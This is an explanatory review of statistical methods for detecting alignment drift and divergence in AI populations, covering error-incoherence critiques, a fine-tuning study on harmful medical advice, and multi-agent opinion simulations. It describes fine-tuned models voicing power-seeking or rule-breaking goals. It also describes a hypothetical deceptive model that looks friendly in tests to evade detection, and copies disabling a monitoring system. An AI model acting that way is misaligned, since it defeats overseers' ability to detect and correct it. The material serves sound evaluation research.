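The same would happen if the model were right 999 times in 1,000. Whenever the most common answer is correct, all the error counts as variance, however rare the errors are. If the model instead gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine, the variance term is still 3.07 but the total error is 24.6, so error-incoherence is only 0.125. Graham and colleagues ran the original code on invented cases like these:

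| Nine answers to a three-option question | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| eight correct, one wrong | 1.000 |
| four correct, three for one wrong option, two for the other | 0.997 |
| three for each option | 0.940 |
| one correct, eight for the same wrong option | 0.125 |

A model that is nearly always right thus scores higher than one that spreads its answers evenly over all the options.

The problem also affects whole sets of questions, where error-incoherence is roughly the number of draws that differ from the model's usual answer divided by the number that are wrong. Imagine ten questions with nine draws each. A small model always gives the same wrong answer on five questions. On each of the other five, it is right six times and picks the same wrong option three times. It makes 60 errors, 15 of which differ from its usual answer, so its score is 0.25. A larger model is always right on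 the first five questions and right eight times out of nine on each of the others. It makes five errors, all of which differ from its usual answer, so its score is 1. The larger model departs from its usual answer a third as often as the small one, but its error-incoherence is four times as high.

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the three model families:

- the entropy of the answers, which is zero when all draws agree and grows as they spread over more options
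- how often two draws disagree
- how often a draw differs from the model's usual answer
- how often a model misses a question that it usually gets right

On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in every family. The same was true on GPQA.

These results are consistent with the claim that variance shrinks more slowly than bias, since variance can fall while its share of a shrinking total error rises. A score of 1 is also correct in one sense for the reliable model, because its one error is not what it usually does. But a high score does not show that a model behaves erratically.

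Hägele and colleagues report similar trends with the Brier score, a squared-error measure, but error-incoherence calculated this way also rises with accuracy. If a model is right with probability *s* and otherwise always picks the same wrong option, the variance share is exactly *s*. The objection is weaker against the finding on reasoning length, where error-incoherence rose as accuracy fell. This mechanism alone would have made error-incoherence fall too.

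The re-analysis came out on 8 October 2026, and Hägele and colleagues do not appear to have answered it yet, though they did respond to earlier critics. One of the authors agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" in the discussion below *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique by the LessWrong user RobertM. Sohl-Dickstein replied separately that the measure covers only the relative contribution of variance to error, and that greater intelligence did not consistently reduce that contribution.

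### Contradictions between answers to the same question

Graham and colleagues also ran an experiment that does not need correct answers. They wrote 175 questions on which, in their judgement, ambiguity or indifference would not excuse contradictory answers. One asks whether a model has goals that its developers did not intend, and another asks what it would do if it could copy itself to servers they do not control. Each model answered every question 20 times. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, grouped compatible answers, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the groups. The entropy is 0 if all the answers are compatible and 0.69 if they split evenly between two positions.

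The 16 general-purpose models averaged 0.06. The other 13 were versions of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had fine-tuned on narrow material, such as code with security flaws or examples of cheating on tasks. The version trained on insecure code averaged 0.89, a wider spread than an even split between two positions would produce. One of its answers about unintended goals described seeking power, and another described breaking rules to improve the world.

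Narrow training may have damaged these models. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 94% to 78% in the version trained on insecure code and to 74% in the version trained on cheating. But most of the other fine-tuned models lost no accuracy, so this kind of damage cannot explain all the contradictions. *Your model organisms might be fried* reports a related problem in models that researchers had deliberately given a flaw to study. These models had less consistent preferences than the original models and followed instructions less well.

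To separate the effect of wording from that of repetition, the researchers asked 20 mostly factual questions in three ways each, for example with a note that the user was an expert or a novice, and collected 20 answers to each version. Where a model's answers varied appreciably, the spread within a single wording was several times the extra spread between wordings, so most of the inconsistency was random variation between repeated answers.

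The results depend on one main judge and on the researchers' choice of questions. A smaller judge model gave similar groupings, but the questions may favour general-purpose models, because the questions counted as clear-cut are largely those that developers already train these models to answer consistently. Twenty draws can also miss rare positions. A position that appears in 5% of answers has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of being absent from all twenty.

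If 100 copies of the insecure-code model each answered the question about unintended goals once, some would claim to seek power and others would claim good intentions. The copies would seem to have split into distinct groups, even though each could give either answer if asked again.

### What the variance share implies for shared aims

Error-incoherence describes the scatter of one fixed model across draws and, in some tests, across prompts. The design has no separate instances with their own memories or weight updates, so it contains no between-instance variance. Extending it to a population would require another term. For one question, scored 1 if the answer supports the aim and 0 if it doesn't, with supporting answers as the target:

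error = (1 − population mean)² + V(instance) + V(draw)

In population A from the earlier example, every copy fails at random 10% of the time, and the terms are 0.01, 0 and 0.09. In population B, a tenth of the copies always fail, and the terms are 0.01, 0.09 and 0. The variance share is 0.9 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish noise from a lasting difference between copies.

The measure can also miss a coherent shift. Suppose that all copies are identical and become steadily less likely to support the aim on a yes-or-no question:

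| Probability of supporting the aim | Error-incoherence, Kullback-Leibler version | Error-incoherence, squared-error version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Support falls by 35 percentage points between the first row and the third, but the Kullback-Leibler version stays at 1. It changes only once opposition becomes the most common answer. The mean aim score would show the change from the start.

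In a critique of the paper, RobertM asks why anyone should feel reassured by a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Sohl-Dickstein answers that if such a model pursued a goal it was not trained to pursue, that goal would vary across instances and over time. He makes an exception for models trained directly toward a bad goal.

His answer is plausible when the errors vary widely, because copies with different wrong goals would tend to interfere with each other. But a high variance share does not show that the errors differ from one another. In the case with eight correct answers out of nine, error-incoherence would be 1 even if the model picked the same wrong option every time it failed.

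In a large population, random errors can also have a predictable total. If 1,000 copies each have an independent 10% chance of disabling a monitoring system, no single copy's choice is predictable, and the Kullback-Leibler version gives an error-incoherence of 1. Yet about 100 copies will make this same error, with a standard deviation of only 9.5. Averaging over many copies removes the noise and leaves the mean, as averaging o4-mini's answers did. The danger depends on how often the copies fail and how much harm each failure does, and error-incoherence does not measure either one.

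RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about deceptive models. Sohl-Dickstein expects a model that secretly works toward its own goal to show high bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody intended. RobertM replies to another commenter that such a model could look friendly during testing. If it gave the desired answer in nearly every test, its measured bias would be close to zero and its few slips would count as variance. So the decomposition can detect a consistent wrong aim only on tasks where the model acts on that aim.

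## Models fine-tuned by known amounts

Researchers can check a method for detecting shifts by applying it to models they have changed on purpose. In October 2026, Kaplan did this with two small open models. Qwen3.5-9B has a reasoning mode that the user can switch on or off, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct always answers directly. Kaplan fine-tuned both on medical advice and varied how much of the advice was harmful.

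### The design

Kaplan used the same 6,000 questions for every fine-tune on medical advice. An existing dataset gives a correct answer and a subtly harmful answer to each question, and he mixed the two in fixed proportions. He trained Qwen on eleven mixtures, with harmful shares from 0 to 100%, and Llama on four. The amount of training was always the same, so the versions of each model differ only in the share of harmful answers they were trained on.

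The matched baseline is the version trained only on correct answers, because harmless fine-tuning also changes behaviour. Training on correct advice lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points for Llama and by 31 points for Qwen with its reasoning switched off. If the unmodified model were the baseline, these drops would be wrongly counted as effects of the harmful advice.

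The main test has 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would decline resources or access its task does not require. Each question, or stem, has six phrasings, and each version of the model answers every phrasing twice, for 360 answers per version. The human-oversight questions described earlier form a second test of the same size, and a third test has 35 harmful requests. Drift is the difference between two versions in the share of answers that a separate model, the classifier, counts as aligned.

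Each comparison pairs answers to the same prompt, which cancels the prompt effects. To calculate a 95% confidence interval, Kaplan drew 30 stems at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and recalculated the drift. He did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. He resampled whole stems to keep each stem's six phrasings together, because their answers are correlated.

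### Comparing a model with itself

The two sets of answers from each version also provide a null test. Both come from the same weights and settings, so the true difference between them is zero. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* that this holds however biased the judge is, because the bias affects both sets equally.

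Kaplan ran the null test on 40 combinations of model version and settings. The two sets typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. This result alone is weak evidence that the intervals are wide enough, because even if they wrongly excluded zero 10% of the time, there would be a 22% chance of two or fewer exclusions in 40. The other tests add support, with one exclusion in 40 on oversight and none in 40 on harmful requests. At a 10% error rate, the chance of three or fewer exclusions in 120 independent comparisons would be about 0.2%.

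A null test covers only the sources of variation that differ between its two samples. When Kaplan tested the unmodified Qwen on two servers, its aligned share was 2.8 points lower on the later one, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.6 points. The comparison suggested a drift even though the weights had not changed. Most of the gap disappeared when he excluded answers that took no position. An observer who measures a deployed population in March and again in June could face the same problem, because the hardware may have changed in between.

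A null test can also check the software that generates the answers. Kaplan also tested a faster way of generating text, in which a small model proposes words and the full model accepts or replaces them. The acceptance rule guarantees the same distribution of answers as the full model alone, apart from rounding, so any real difference in scores indicates a software fault. This check found two faults during development.

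### Noise from the classifier, the model and the training run

Scoring the same answers twice measures the classifier's random noise. The null test measures that noise plus the model's own randomness, so subtracting the first from the second isolates the model's randomness. When two versions are compared, any variance beyond these two sources reflects differences between the versions that depend on the question. In six self-interest comparisons, the classifier contributed 2 to 16% of the variance and the models' randomness 73 to 96%. At the classifier's highest share, 16%, a perfectly repeatable classifier would narrow the confidence interval by only about 8% (1 − √0.84), while doubling the number of stems would narrow it by 29%.

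Scoring answers twice does not reveal mistakes that the classifier makes every time. Kaplan argues that such mistakes largely cancel in a before-and-after comparison, as constant leniency does, but missed cases also shrink the measured change. Suppose that the classifier flags a share *h* of misaligned answers and wrongly flags a share *g* of aligned ones. If the true misaligned share rises from m₁ to m₂, then

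measured rise = (h − g) × (m₂ − m₁)

The classifier Kaplan used for medical answers flagged 77% of known harmful answers and none of the correct ones, so a true rise of 10 points would appear as 7.7 points. The null test cannot reveal this loss of sensitivity, because the measured rise is zero for any *h* and *g* when m₁ equals m₂.

Training is random too. Kaplan repeated three of the fine-tunes with the same data but a different random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training:

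| Fine-tune | Self-interest drift, first seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% harmful | −1.2 points | −2.3 points |
| Qwen, reasoning on, 100% harmful | −12.1 | −12.4 |
| Llama, 100% harmful | −30.6 | −25.3 |

Each pair agreed within its confidence intervals, but three pairs are too few to show that the seed rarely matters. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, using two seeds. The insecure code made two models significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three others with only one. That does not prove the seed mattered for those three, since similar effects can fall on either side of the significance threshold. For Llama-3.1-70B, the shift was 0.99 with one seed and 2.06 with the other, on a scale from 0 to 10.

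The choice of data may matter more. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment from narrow fine-tuning depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. When Kaplan used risky financial advice instead of medical advice, self-interest drift was larger on Llama, at 41 points, but it was only 6 points on Qwen with reasoning on.

### The smallest shift the test can detect

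The minimum detectable shift follows from the standard error. A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a shift when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true shift were exactly 1.96 standard errors, random error would put the estimate below the threshold half the time. To exceed it 80% of the time, the true shift has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, because a normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its true value only 20% of the time. Thus

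minimum detectable shift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

For 90% power the multiplier is 3.24. Kaplan gives these values for comparisons that showed little or no drift:

| Model | Approximate aligned share | Minimum detectable shift, self-interest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 95% | 2.5 to 3.2 points |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 85% | 6.5 to 8.0 |
| Llama | 63% | 8.3 to 10.8 |

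The test is more precise near 95% because yes-or-no answers vary less there. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of stems, so halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many stems. In the comparison with a detection limit of 10.8 points, detecting a 5-point shift would take 30 × (10.8/5)², or about 140 stems.

By the same rule, changes in rare behaviour are hard to measure. Suppose a model's misaligned share rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. With *n* independent answers from each version, the standard error of the difference is √[(0.004 × 0.996 + 0.009 × 0.991)/n]. Setting 2.8 standard errors equal to the difference of 0.005 gives *n* of about 4,000. Repeated answers to a handful of questions would not be enough, because they are not independent.

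Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Gelman (2018) simulated a study with only 10% power and found that its significant estimates averaged more than three times the true effect. Choosing the largest of several effects exaggerates it in a similar way. In Kaplan's preliminary run, which covered seven dispositions, the version trained on harmful advice fell by about 18 points on self-interest. In the main experiment, for which he wrote new questions, it fell by 12 points. An aim score that combines unrelated aims can also miss a large change in one of them. In the preliminary run, the average over all seven dispositions moved by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise.

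### How large a change could remain undetected

A non-significant result does not show that nothing changed. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains that a study cannot show that an effect is exactly zero, but it can reject effects of a chosen size B or larger. The observer runs two one-sided tests, one against a shift of −B or below and the other against a shift of +B or above. If both reject at the 5% level, the observer concludes that the true shift lies between −B and +B. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval fits inside that range, because the interval leaves out 5% on each side.

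Kaplan reports the smallest *B* that passes, which he calls the equivalence bound:

| Comparison on self-interest | Measured drift | 90% interval | Equivalence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% harmful and baseline | −1.2 points | −2.9 to +0.9 | 2.9 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% harmful and baseline | −4.7 | −9.2 to +0.3 | 9.2 |
| Llama, baseline and unmodified model | −2.2 | −8.6 to +4.2 | 8.6 |

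None of these drifts is statistically significant at the 5% level. The bound of 2.9 rules out a drift of 5 points, but the other two bounds allow a drift of more than 8.

Showing that nothing important has changed takes slightly more data than detecting a change. If the true shift is zero, each one-sided test must succeed about 90% of the time for both to succeed 80% of the time. That requires a *B* of 1.645 + 1.28, or about 2.9 standard errors. The observer should also choose *B* before seeing the data. Kaplan fixed *B* in advance in his earlier study, but in the drift study he added the bounds and the 5-point reference afterwards.

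These bounds account only for sampling error, not for differences between servers or missing answers. The comparison with a bound of 2.9 points used different servers, and if that added 3 points, the bound would exceed 5. Kaplan also placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in the unmodified Qwen's context and found a self-interest bound of 2.5 points. The model ran out of space while reasoning and left 55 of the 790 test prompts (7%) unanswered. The bound covers only the answered prompts, so the true drift could exceed 2.5 points if most of the missing answers would have been misaligned.

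### A change that appears only with reasoning off

The bound of 2.9 points at a 75% harmful share seems to show that the fine-tuning had little effect. Kaplan then tested the same weights with reasoning switched off:

| Harmful share | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
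| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At 75%, the drift was about 1 point with reasoning on and 30 with it off. On medical questions outside the training set, the same weights gave harmful answers 2% of the time with reasoning and 42% without it. A model's mean score can therefore stay the same even though its disposition has changed. Asking more questions in the same reasoning setting would not have helped.

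Kaplan also measured the model's internal activity along a direction associated with power-seeking. At a 75% harmful share, this measurement had moved 71% of the way from the baseline to the fully harmful version. This supports the view that the weights had changed, but the measurement is not specific to harm. Fine-tuning on correct advice had already moved it about twice as far as the harmful content later did, without making the answers less aligned.

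Part of the gap between the two settings is a ceiling effect. Reasoning raises the baseline's aligned share from about 88% to 97%, which leaves less room for differences. Log-odds give a rough estimate of how much this explains. With reasoning off, the aligned share is 87.8% for the baseline and 57.4% for the 75% version, a drop of 1.68 in log-odds. With reasoning on, the same drop from the baseline's 96.6% would give 84.2%, a fall of about 12 points. The measured fall was about 1 point, so on the log-odds scale the ceiling cannot account for most of the reduction in the effect.

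Kaplan suggests two further explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers directly. Alternatively, reasoning may allow the model's original safety training to prevail. When he limited the reasoning to 256 tokens (short pieces of text), drift at a 75% harmful share fell from 21 points to 5. In a separate run, 256 tokens of repeated dots reduced it from 23 to 15, though this effect is less certain. If the dots do help, then having a reasoning phase matters whatever it contains, which supports the first explanation. But the model's own reasoning hid clearly more drift than the dots did, so its content must matter too.

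Models sometimes look less safe when they reason at length. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studied models after fine-tuning on reasoning data and found that harmful replies came mainly from answers that used extended thinking. This fits the idea that a change appears most strongly in the mode that the training used, although the study was not designed to test it. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared ten models that can answer with or without long reasoning and found that they tended to be less safe with it when nobody was trying to break their safeguards. An observer who tests a model in only one of these settings cannot assume that a problem would show up there.

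The treatment of unfinished answers also matters. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of space and asked again. When he instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and had the model answer, a drift of about 4 points became detectable at a 75% harmful share. The drift may be larger in the longest deliberations, so discarding them could make a model look less changed than it is.

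The study has one author and covers two models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. With reasoning on, drift appeared suddenly at 90%, but most mixtures had a single training run, so this result needs replication. Deliberate fine-tuning on bad advice may also change a model differently from a company's routine update or months of accumulated memory.

### From one set of weights to a population

Each version in this experiment is one set of weights, so more answers from it give a more precise mean but don't measure how other copies might differ. The repeated training runs come closest to measuring that spread, because copies trained separately on the same data would differ at least because of their seeds. Llama's two runs were 5.3 points apart, which gives an estimated standard deviation of 5.3/√2, or 3.7 points, including sampling noise. With only two runs, the upper 95% confidence limit is about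 32 times that estimate, so the spread remains almost unknown.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) also followed the average answers of one set of weights at a time. The study asked models 550 questions on contested topics at successive stages of training and collected five answers to each. Training Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, raised that probability by 0.01. The average answers of two copies of a model can therefore diverge if the copies are trained on different data. But the study did not train several copies on each dataset, so it could not measure how much copies with similar training differ.

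Researchers could also use models fine-tuned by known amounts to test a method for detecting spread. Kaplan's results for Qwen with reasoning off can illustrate this with two hypothetical populations of ten instances. In the first, all ten were fine-tuned on the 25% harmful mixture, so the mean aligned share is 4.7 points below the baseline and the instances differ only because of differences between training runs. In the second, nine are baseline versions and one was fine-tuned only on harmful advice, so the mean is 4.3 points below the baseline and the between-instance variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.429², or about 0.017. Because the means are nearly equal, a test that pools the answers could hardly separate the two populations, but a test that records which instance gave each answer would find one instance in the second population 43 points below the rest.

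## Simulated discussions in which mean and spread move separately

Kaplan tested each fine-tuned model alone. When instances talk to each other, their average position and the spread around it can both change, and neither change can be inferred from the other. Nasim and Fay measured both in 30 agents that ran on the same model. Each agent had a persona (an age band, an occupation, a location, a news habit and a writing style) and an assigned starting attitude to a claim. In each of 33 rounds, every agent read the current opinions of four others and rewrote its own. Nasim and Fay ran the simulation 20 times for each of eight claims, without any outside campaign.

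The agents never gave or saw a number, because asking them for ratings might have changed what they wrote next. A separate model, called the stance probe, scored their opinions from −1 to +1 only after each run. The probe recovered the assigned starting attitudes with an average error of 0.15. A larger model from the same family rescored 320 opinions, and its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the probe's, but no human readers have checked them.

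The mean stance fell by 0.15 on the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism and rose by 0.15 on the claim that vaccination has reduced child mortality. The changes on the other six claims were between these two values. The variance fell on all eight claims, by 29 to 45%. Across claims, the correlation between the size of the change in the mean and the change in variance was only 0.17.

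Eight claims are too few to show that the changes in mean and variance are unrelated, since the 95% confidence interval for their correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The variance fell whether the mean rose or fell, which is stronger evidence that the two can move separately.

A single cause could still produce both changes. Suppose that every agent moves a fraction *f* of the way toward a default position *d* that the underlying model favours. Then

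new mean = old mean + f × (d − old mean)

new variance = (1 − f)² × old variance

Which way the mean moves depends on *d*, but the variance shrinks by the same factor for every claim. Nasim and Fay list a default of −0.99 for the autism claim and +0.89 for the child mortality claim, a gap of 1.88. The two populations started with the same attitudes and their means ended 0.30 apart, so *f* would be 0.30/1.88, or 0.16. The variance would then fall by 1 − 0.84², or 29%, which matches the smallest loss Nasim and Fay observed. Larger losses would need a further cause, such as agents copying each other's views, which can reduce variance by chance even when no view has an advantage.

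### Matched baselines and campaigns

Nasim and Fay also ran simulations with a campaign agent arguing for the claim, one arguing against it, or both. They compared each campaign run with a run that had the same network, personas and starting attitudes but no campaign agent. This comparison removes the drift that would have happened without a campaign. On the autism claim, drift made up about two fifths of the raw change in the mean when both agents campaigned.

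The subtraction isolates the effect of what the campaigners did, which was not always what the researchers had asked for. The agent told to argue that the vaccine causes autism argued the opposite in 97% of its messages. A study of this kind therefore has to check what the campaigners said as well as the effect it had.

### Variance within and between communities

In some runs, the researchers divided the agents into two equal communities and made ties within a community four times as likely as ties between them. In the most segregated version, they also sorted the starting attitudes, so that nearly everyone in one community rejected the claim while the other held mixed views. The total variance then has two parts:

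total variance = average variance within communities + variance of the community means

For two equal communities whose means are a distance *G* apart, the second part is (G/2)². On the claim that economic growth can be fully decoupled from carbon emissions, the communities started 0.89 apart, which gives 0.445², or 0.20. Without campaigns, this part changed as follows:

| Claim | Between-community variance at the start | At the end |
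|---|---|---|
| Growth can be decoupled from emissions | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Vaccination has reduced child mortality | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| MMR vaccine causes autism | 0.23 | 0.12 |

The populations lost much of the variance between communities but kept more of the variance within them. Campaigns removed a further 0.03 to 0.08 of the between-community variance and changed the within-community variance by at most 0.03.

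Two communities differ a little even when agents are assigned to them at random. The reported losses imply a total starting variance of about one third, so splitting 30 such agents randomly into two halves would give an average between-group variance of 0.33/30, or about 0.01. The researchers measured a between-group variance of 0.02 or less when they left the attitudes unsorted.

### Six models with the same personas

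The agents in the uninfluenced runs still read each other's opinions, so these runs cannot show whether conversation caused the loss of variance. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) added a control without discussion. The researchers built populations of ten agents from each of six models and had them debate subsidies for electric vehicles for 20 rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a statement, read everyone's statements from the previous round and then filled in a questionnaire. The control agents had the same personas, filled in the same questionnaire and remembered their own history, but did not write or read statements.

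The questionnaire has six statements, three for subsidies and three against, which the agent rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Subtracting 4 from each rating, reversing the sign for the statements against subsidies and dividing by 3 puts every item between −1 and +1. The opinion score is a weighted average of the six. With equal weights, an agent that gives 6 to every supporting statement and 2 to every opposing one scores +0.67. An agent that gives 6 to all six statements scores 0, so agreeing with everything does not count as support.

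In one experiment, five agents had personas strongly in favour of subsidies and five had personas strongly against. The researchers ran it with five of the models:

| Model | Standard deviation after discussion | Without discussion | Agents still on their assigned side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.71 | 0.67 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 97% |
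| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.39 | 0.58 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 60% |

Without discussion, every agent stayed on its assigned side. With discussion, the two clusters stayed separate for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, remained partly separate for Claude Sonnet 5, and disappeared for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. For Opus 5, the variance after discussion was about 80% lower than in the control (0.18² against 0.41²). An observer who tracked only the mean could miss this kind of collapse, or a split.

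The control matters even more for a second set of personas, which had milder opinions spread evenly across the scale. All populations started with a standard deviation of 0.47:

| Model | After discussion | Without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The Opus 5 agents converged just as much when they answered the questionnaire alone as when they held discussions, so discussion does not seem to have caused their agreement. The GPT-4.1 agents drifted apart when left alone. Compared with agents left alone, discussion reduced their spread by 0.26, twice the reduction measured from their starting point. Discussion kept the Sonnet 5 agents' opinions further apart than they would otherwise have been.

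This control removes both the reading and the writing of statements, so it cannot separate their effects. Zheng and colleagues come closer with clones that wrote alone for 30 rounds. Each condition also had only three to five runs. The models differed in spread in much the same way on another issue, a four-day working week (a correlation of 0.95).

When Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues gave agents group labels and more reason to listen to their own group, the spread among GPT-4.1 agents rose from 0.47 to 0.58. They describe this case as outright polarisation, but GPT-4.1 agents without labels or discussion reached 0.60. The labels may therefore have prevented the usual narrowing during discussion without pushing the agents further apart than they would have been alone.

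### Assigned opinions as a starting point

In all these experiments the researchers supplied the initial disagreement. In a pilot where Nasim and Fay let agents choose their own opening opinions, every agent hedged and every opinion scored 0.00. In the study by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues, populations that began neutral stayed together, with a final standard deviation of about 0.03. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) reports that none of five models moved away from a hostile neighbour's position, and that divisions lasted only among agents with an induced confirmation bias.

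Populations can split without such help under other rules. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), simulated agents changed both their opinions and their trust in one another. They started with random opinions and ended in two camps that distrusted each other.

The discussion experiments therefore show whether a model preserves an assigned division of opinion. They are weak evidence about whether copies that start with the same aim would diverge. Such copies have little variance to lose, so the 29 to 45% loss cannot be assumed to apply to them. An opinion held as part of a role also differs from an aim, since an agent playing a subsidy campaigner may give way in a debate without becoming any more or less willing to accept shutdown.

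### Few drifting personas and a distorted distribution

An agent may also never adopt the position it receives. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) based about 1,200 personas on respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each persona had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values. The personas had about six conversations each, in pairs, on topics such as water limits for farmers, and carried summaries of earlier conversations into later ones.

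An AI judge rated the values that each persona expressed. These are the results under the stricter of the paper's two scoring schemes, together with the share of personas that ended up both traditional and survival-oriented:

| Model | Expressed assigned values in first two conversations | Drifted later | Traditional and survival-oriented, as assigned | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 10.3% | 18.4% |
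| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 10.3% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 10.3% | 39.2% |

The share of personas with balanced positions on both scales fell from 19.8% to between 6.6% and 13.0%. Few personas drifted, yet the distribution changed greatly. This is possible because the two measurements have different baselines. The drift rate compares a persona's first two conversations with its whole history, while the change in the distribution is measured from the assigned values.

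If the drift rate counts every move between categories, drift could have added at most 6.4 percentage points to any category for Gemma 4. The traditional and survival-oriented share rose by 28.9 points, so at least 22 of those points must already have been present in the first two conversations. Most of the distortion therefore probably came from personas that did not express their assigned values from the start, although Atif and colleagues suggest that repeated interaction distorts the distribution.

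The drift rates may be too low. A persona's whole history includes its first two conversations, so if it had six and its values shifted by *D* after the second, the average over all six would shift by only 2*D*/3. The judge also read everything before rating both periods in a single reply, which could make the two ratings more alike. On a sample of 40 conversations, the judge agreed only modestly with two human raters, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many topics concern livelihoods, so the conversations might lead any persona to talk about economic security.

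To separate individual change from population change, an observer needs to score the same instances at both times and use the same starting point for both comparisons. The distribution can stay the same while many instances change, if equal numbers move in opposite directions.

### Tests for groups

Studies of opinion dynamics often call two clusters "polarisation" and three or more "fragmentation", as *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) does. For aims, though, two lasting groups are enough to count as fragmentation.

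Nasim and Fay knew the communities in advance. An observer of a deployed population usually has to find groups from the scores, and this can produce a high between-group variance even when there are no real groups. For example, if we split a normal distribution at its mean, the averages of the two halves are 0.80 standard deviations above and below it, so the between-group variance is 0.80², or 64% of the total. To avoid this error, the observer can form the groups from one set of answers and measure the gap between them on another set.

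A mixture model offers a more formal test. It describes the scores as coming from two normal distributions, with five parameters: two means, two variances and the share of instances in one group. A single normal distribution has only two parameters. Since extra parameters improve the fit even when no groups exist, a common criterion charges for them:

BIC = (number of parameters) × log n − 2 × log(likelihood)

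Here *n* is the number of instances, and the likelihood measures how probable the observed scores are under the model. The model with the lower BIC is preferred. With 100 instances, the mixture's three extra parameters add 3 × 4.6, or 13.8, to its BIC, so it has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 6.9 to be preferred.

Two normal curves can also fit a single lopsided distribution better than one normal curve does. Aim scores near 0 or 1 are often lopsided because they cannot go past the end of the scale, so the observer should compare the mixture with a single distribution that allows for this, such as the beta-binomial. As a further check, the observer can simulate many populations from the best single distribution, fit both models to each, and count how often the mixture fits better by at least as much as it did in the real data.

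The dip test does not assume any particular shape for the groups. *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) defines it from the cumulative curve, which gives the share of instances scoring at or below each value.

1. Draw the cumulative curve of the observed scores.
2. Among all distributions with a single peak, find the one whose cumulative curve stays closest to it.
3. Record the largest remaining gap between the two curves. This is the dip.
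4. Compare the dip with those of random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution, a flat distribution that is the hardest single-peaked case to tell from two peaks in large samples.

If half the instances score exactly 0 and half exactly 1, the observed curve makes two jumps of 0.5. A single-peaked distribution can jump only at its peak, so its curve must differ from the observed one by at least 0.25 at the other jump. That minimum difference is the dip. As R Documentation's *Hartigans' Dip Test for Unimodality* explains, a significant result means there are at least two peaks, but it does not give the number of groups. Scores based on a few yes-or-no answers take only a few values, which can produce false peaks. For such scores, the comparison samples should come from simulated instances with the same number of answers.

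All these tests can miss groups that have the same average score but agree to different prompts. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* compares every pair of agents across 30 dimensions of opinion. The distribution of overlap between pairs had one peak at zero at the start, and one positive and one negative peak by the end. The 638,400 pooled pairs come from only 3,200 agents in eight runs, so a test that treated the pairs as independent would greatly understate the uncertainty.

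### Why two groups may produce only one peak

Take two equal groups whose scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ and with means a distance *G* apart. At the midpoint between the means, one curve is falling as steeply as the other is rising, so the combined curve is level there. It has a peak at that point if it bends downward and a valley if it bends upward. The bend of a normal curve at a distance *u* from its mean is

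height of the curve × (u²/σ² − 1)/σ²

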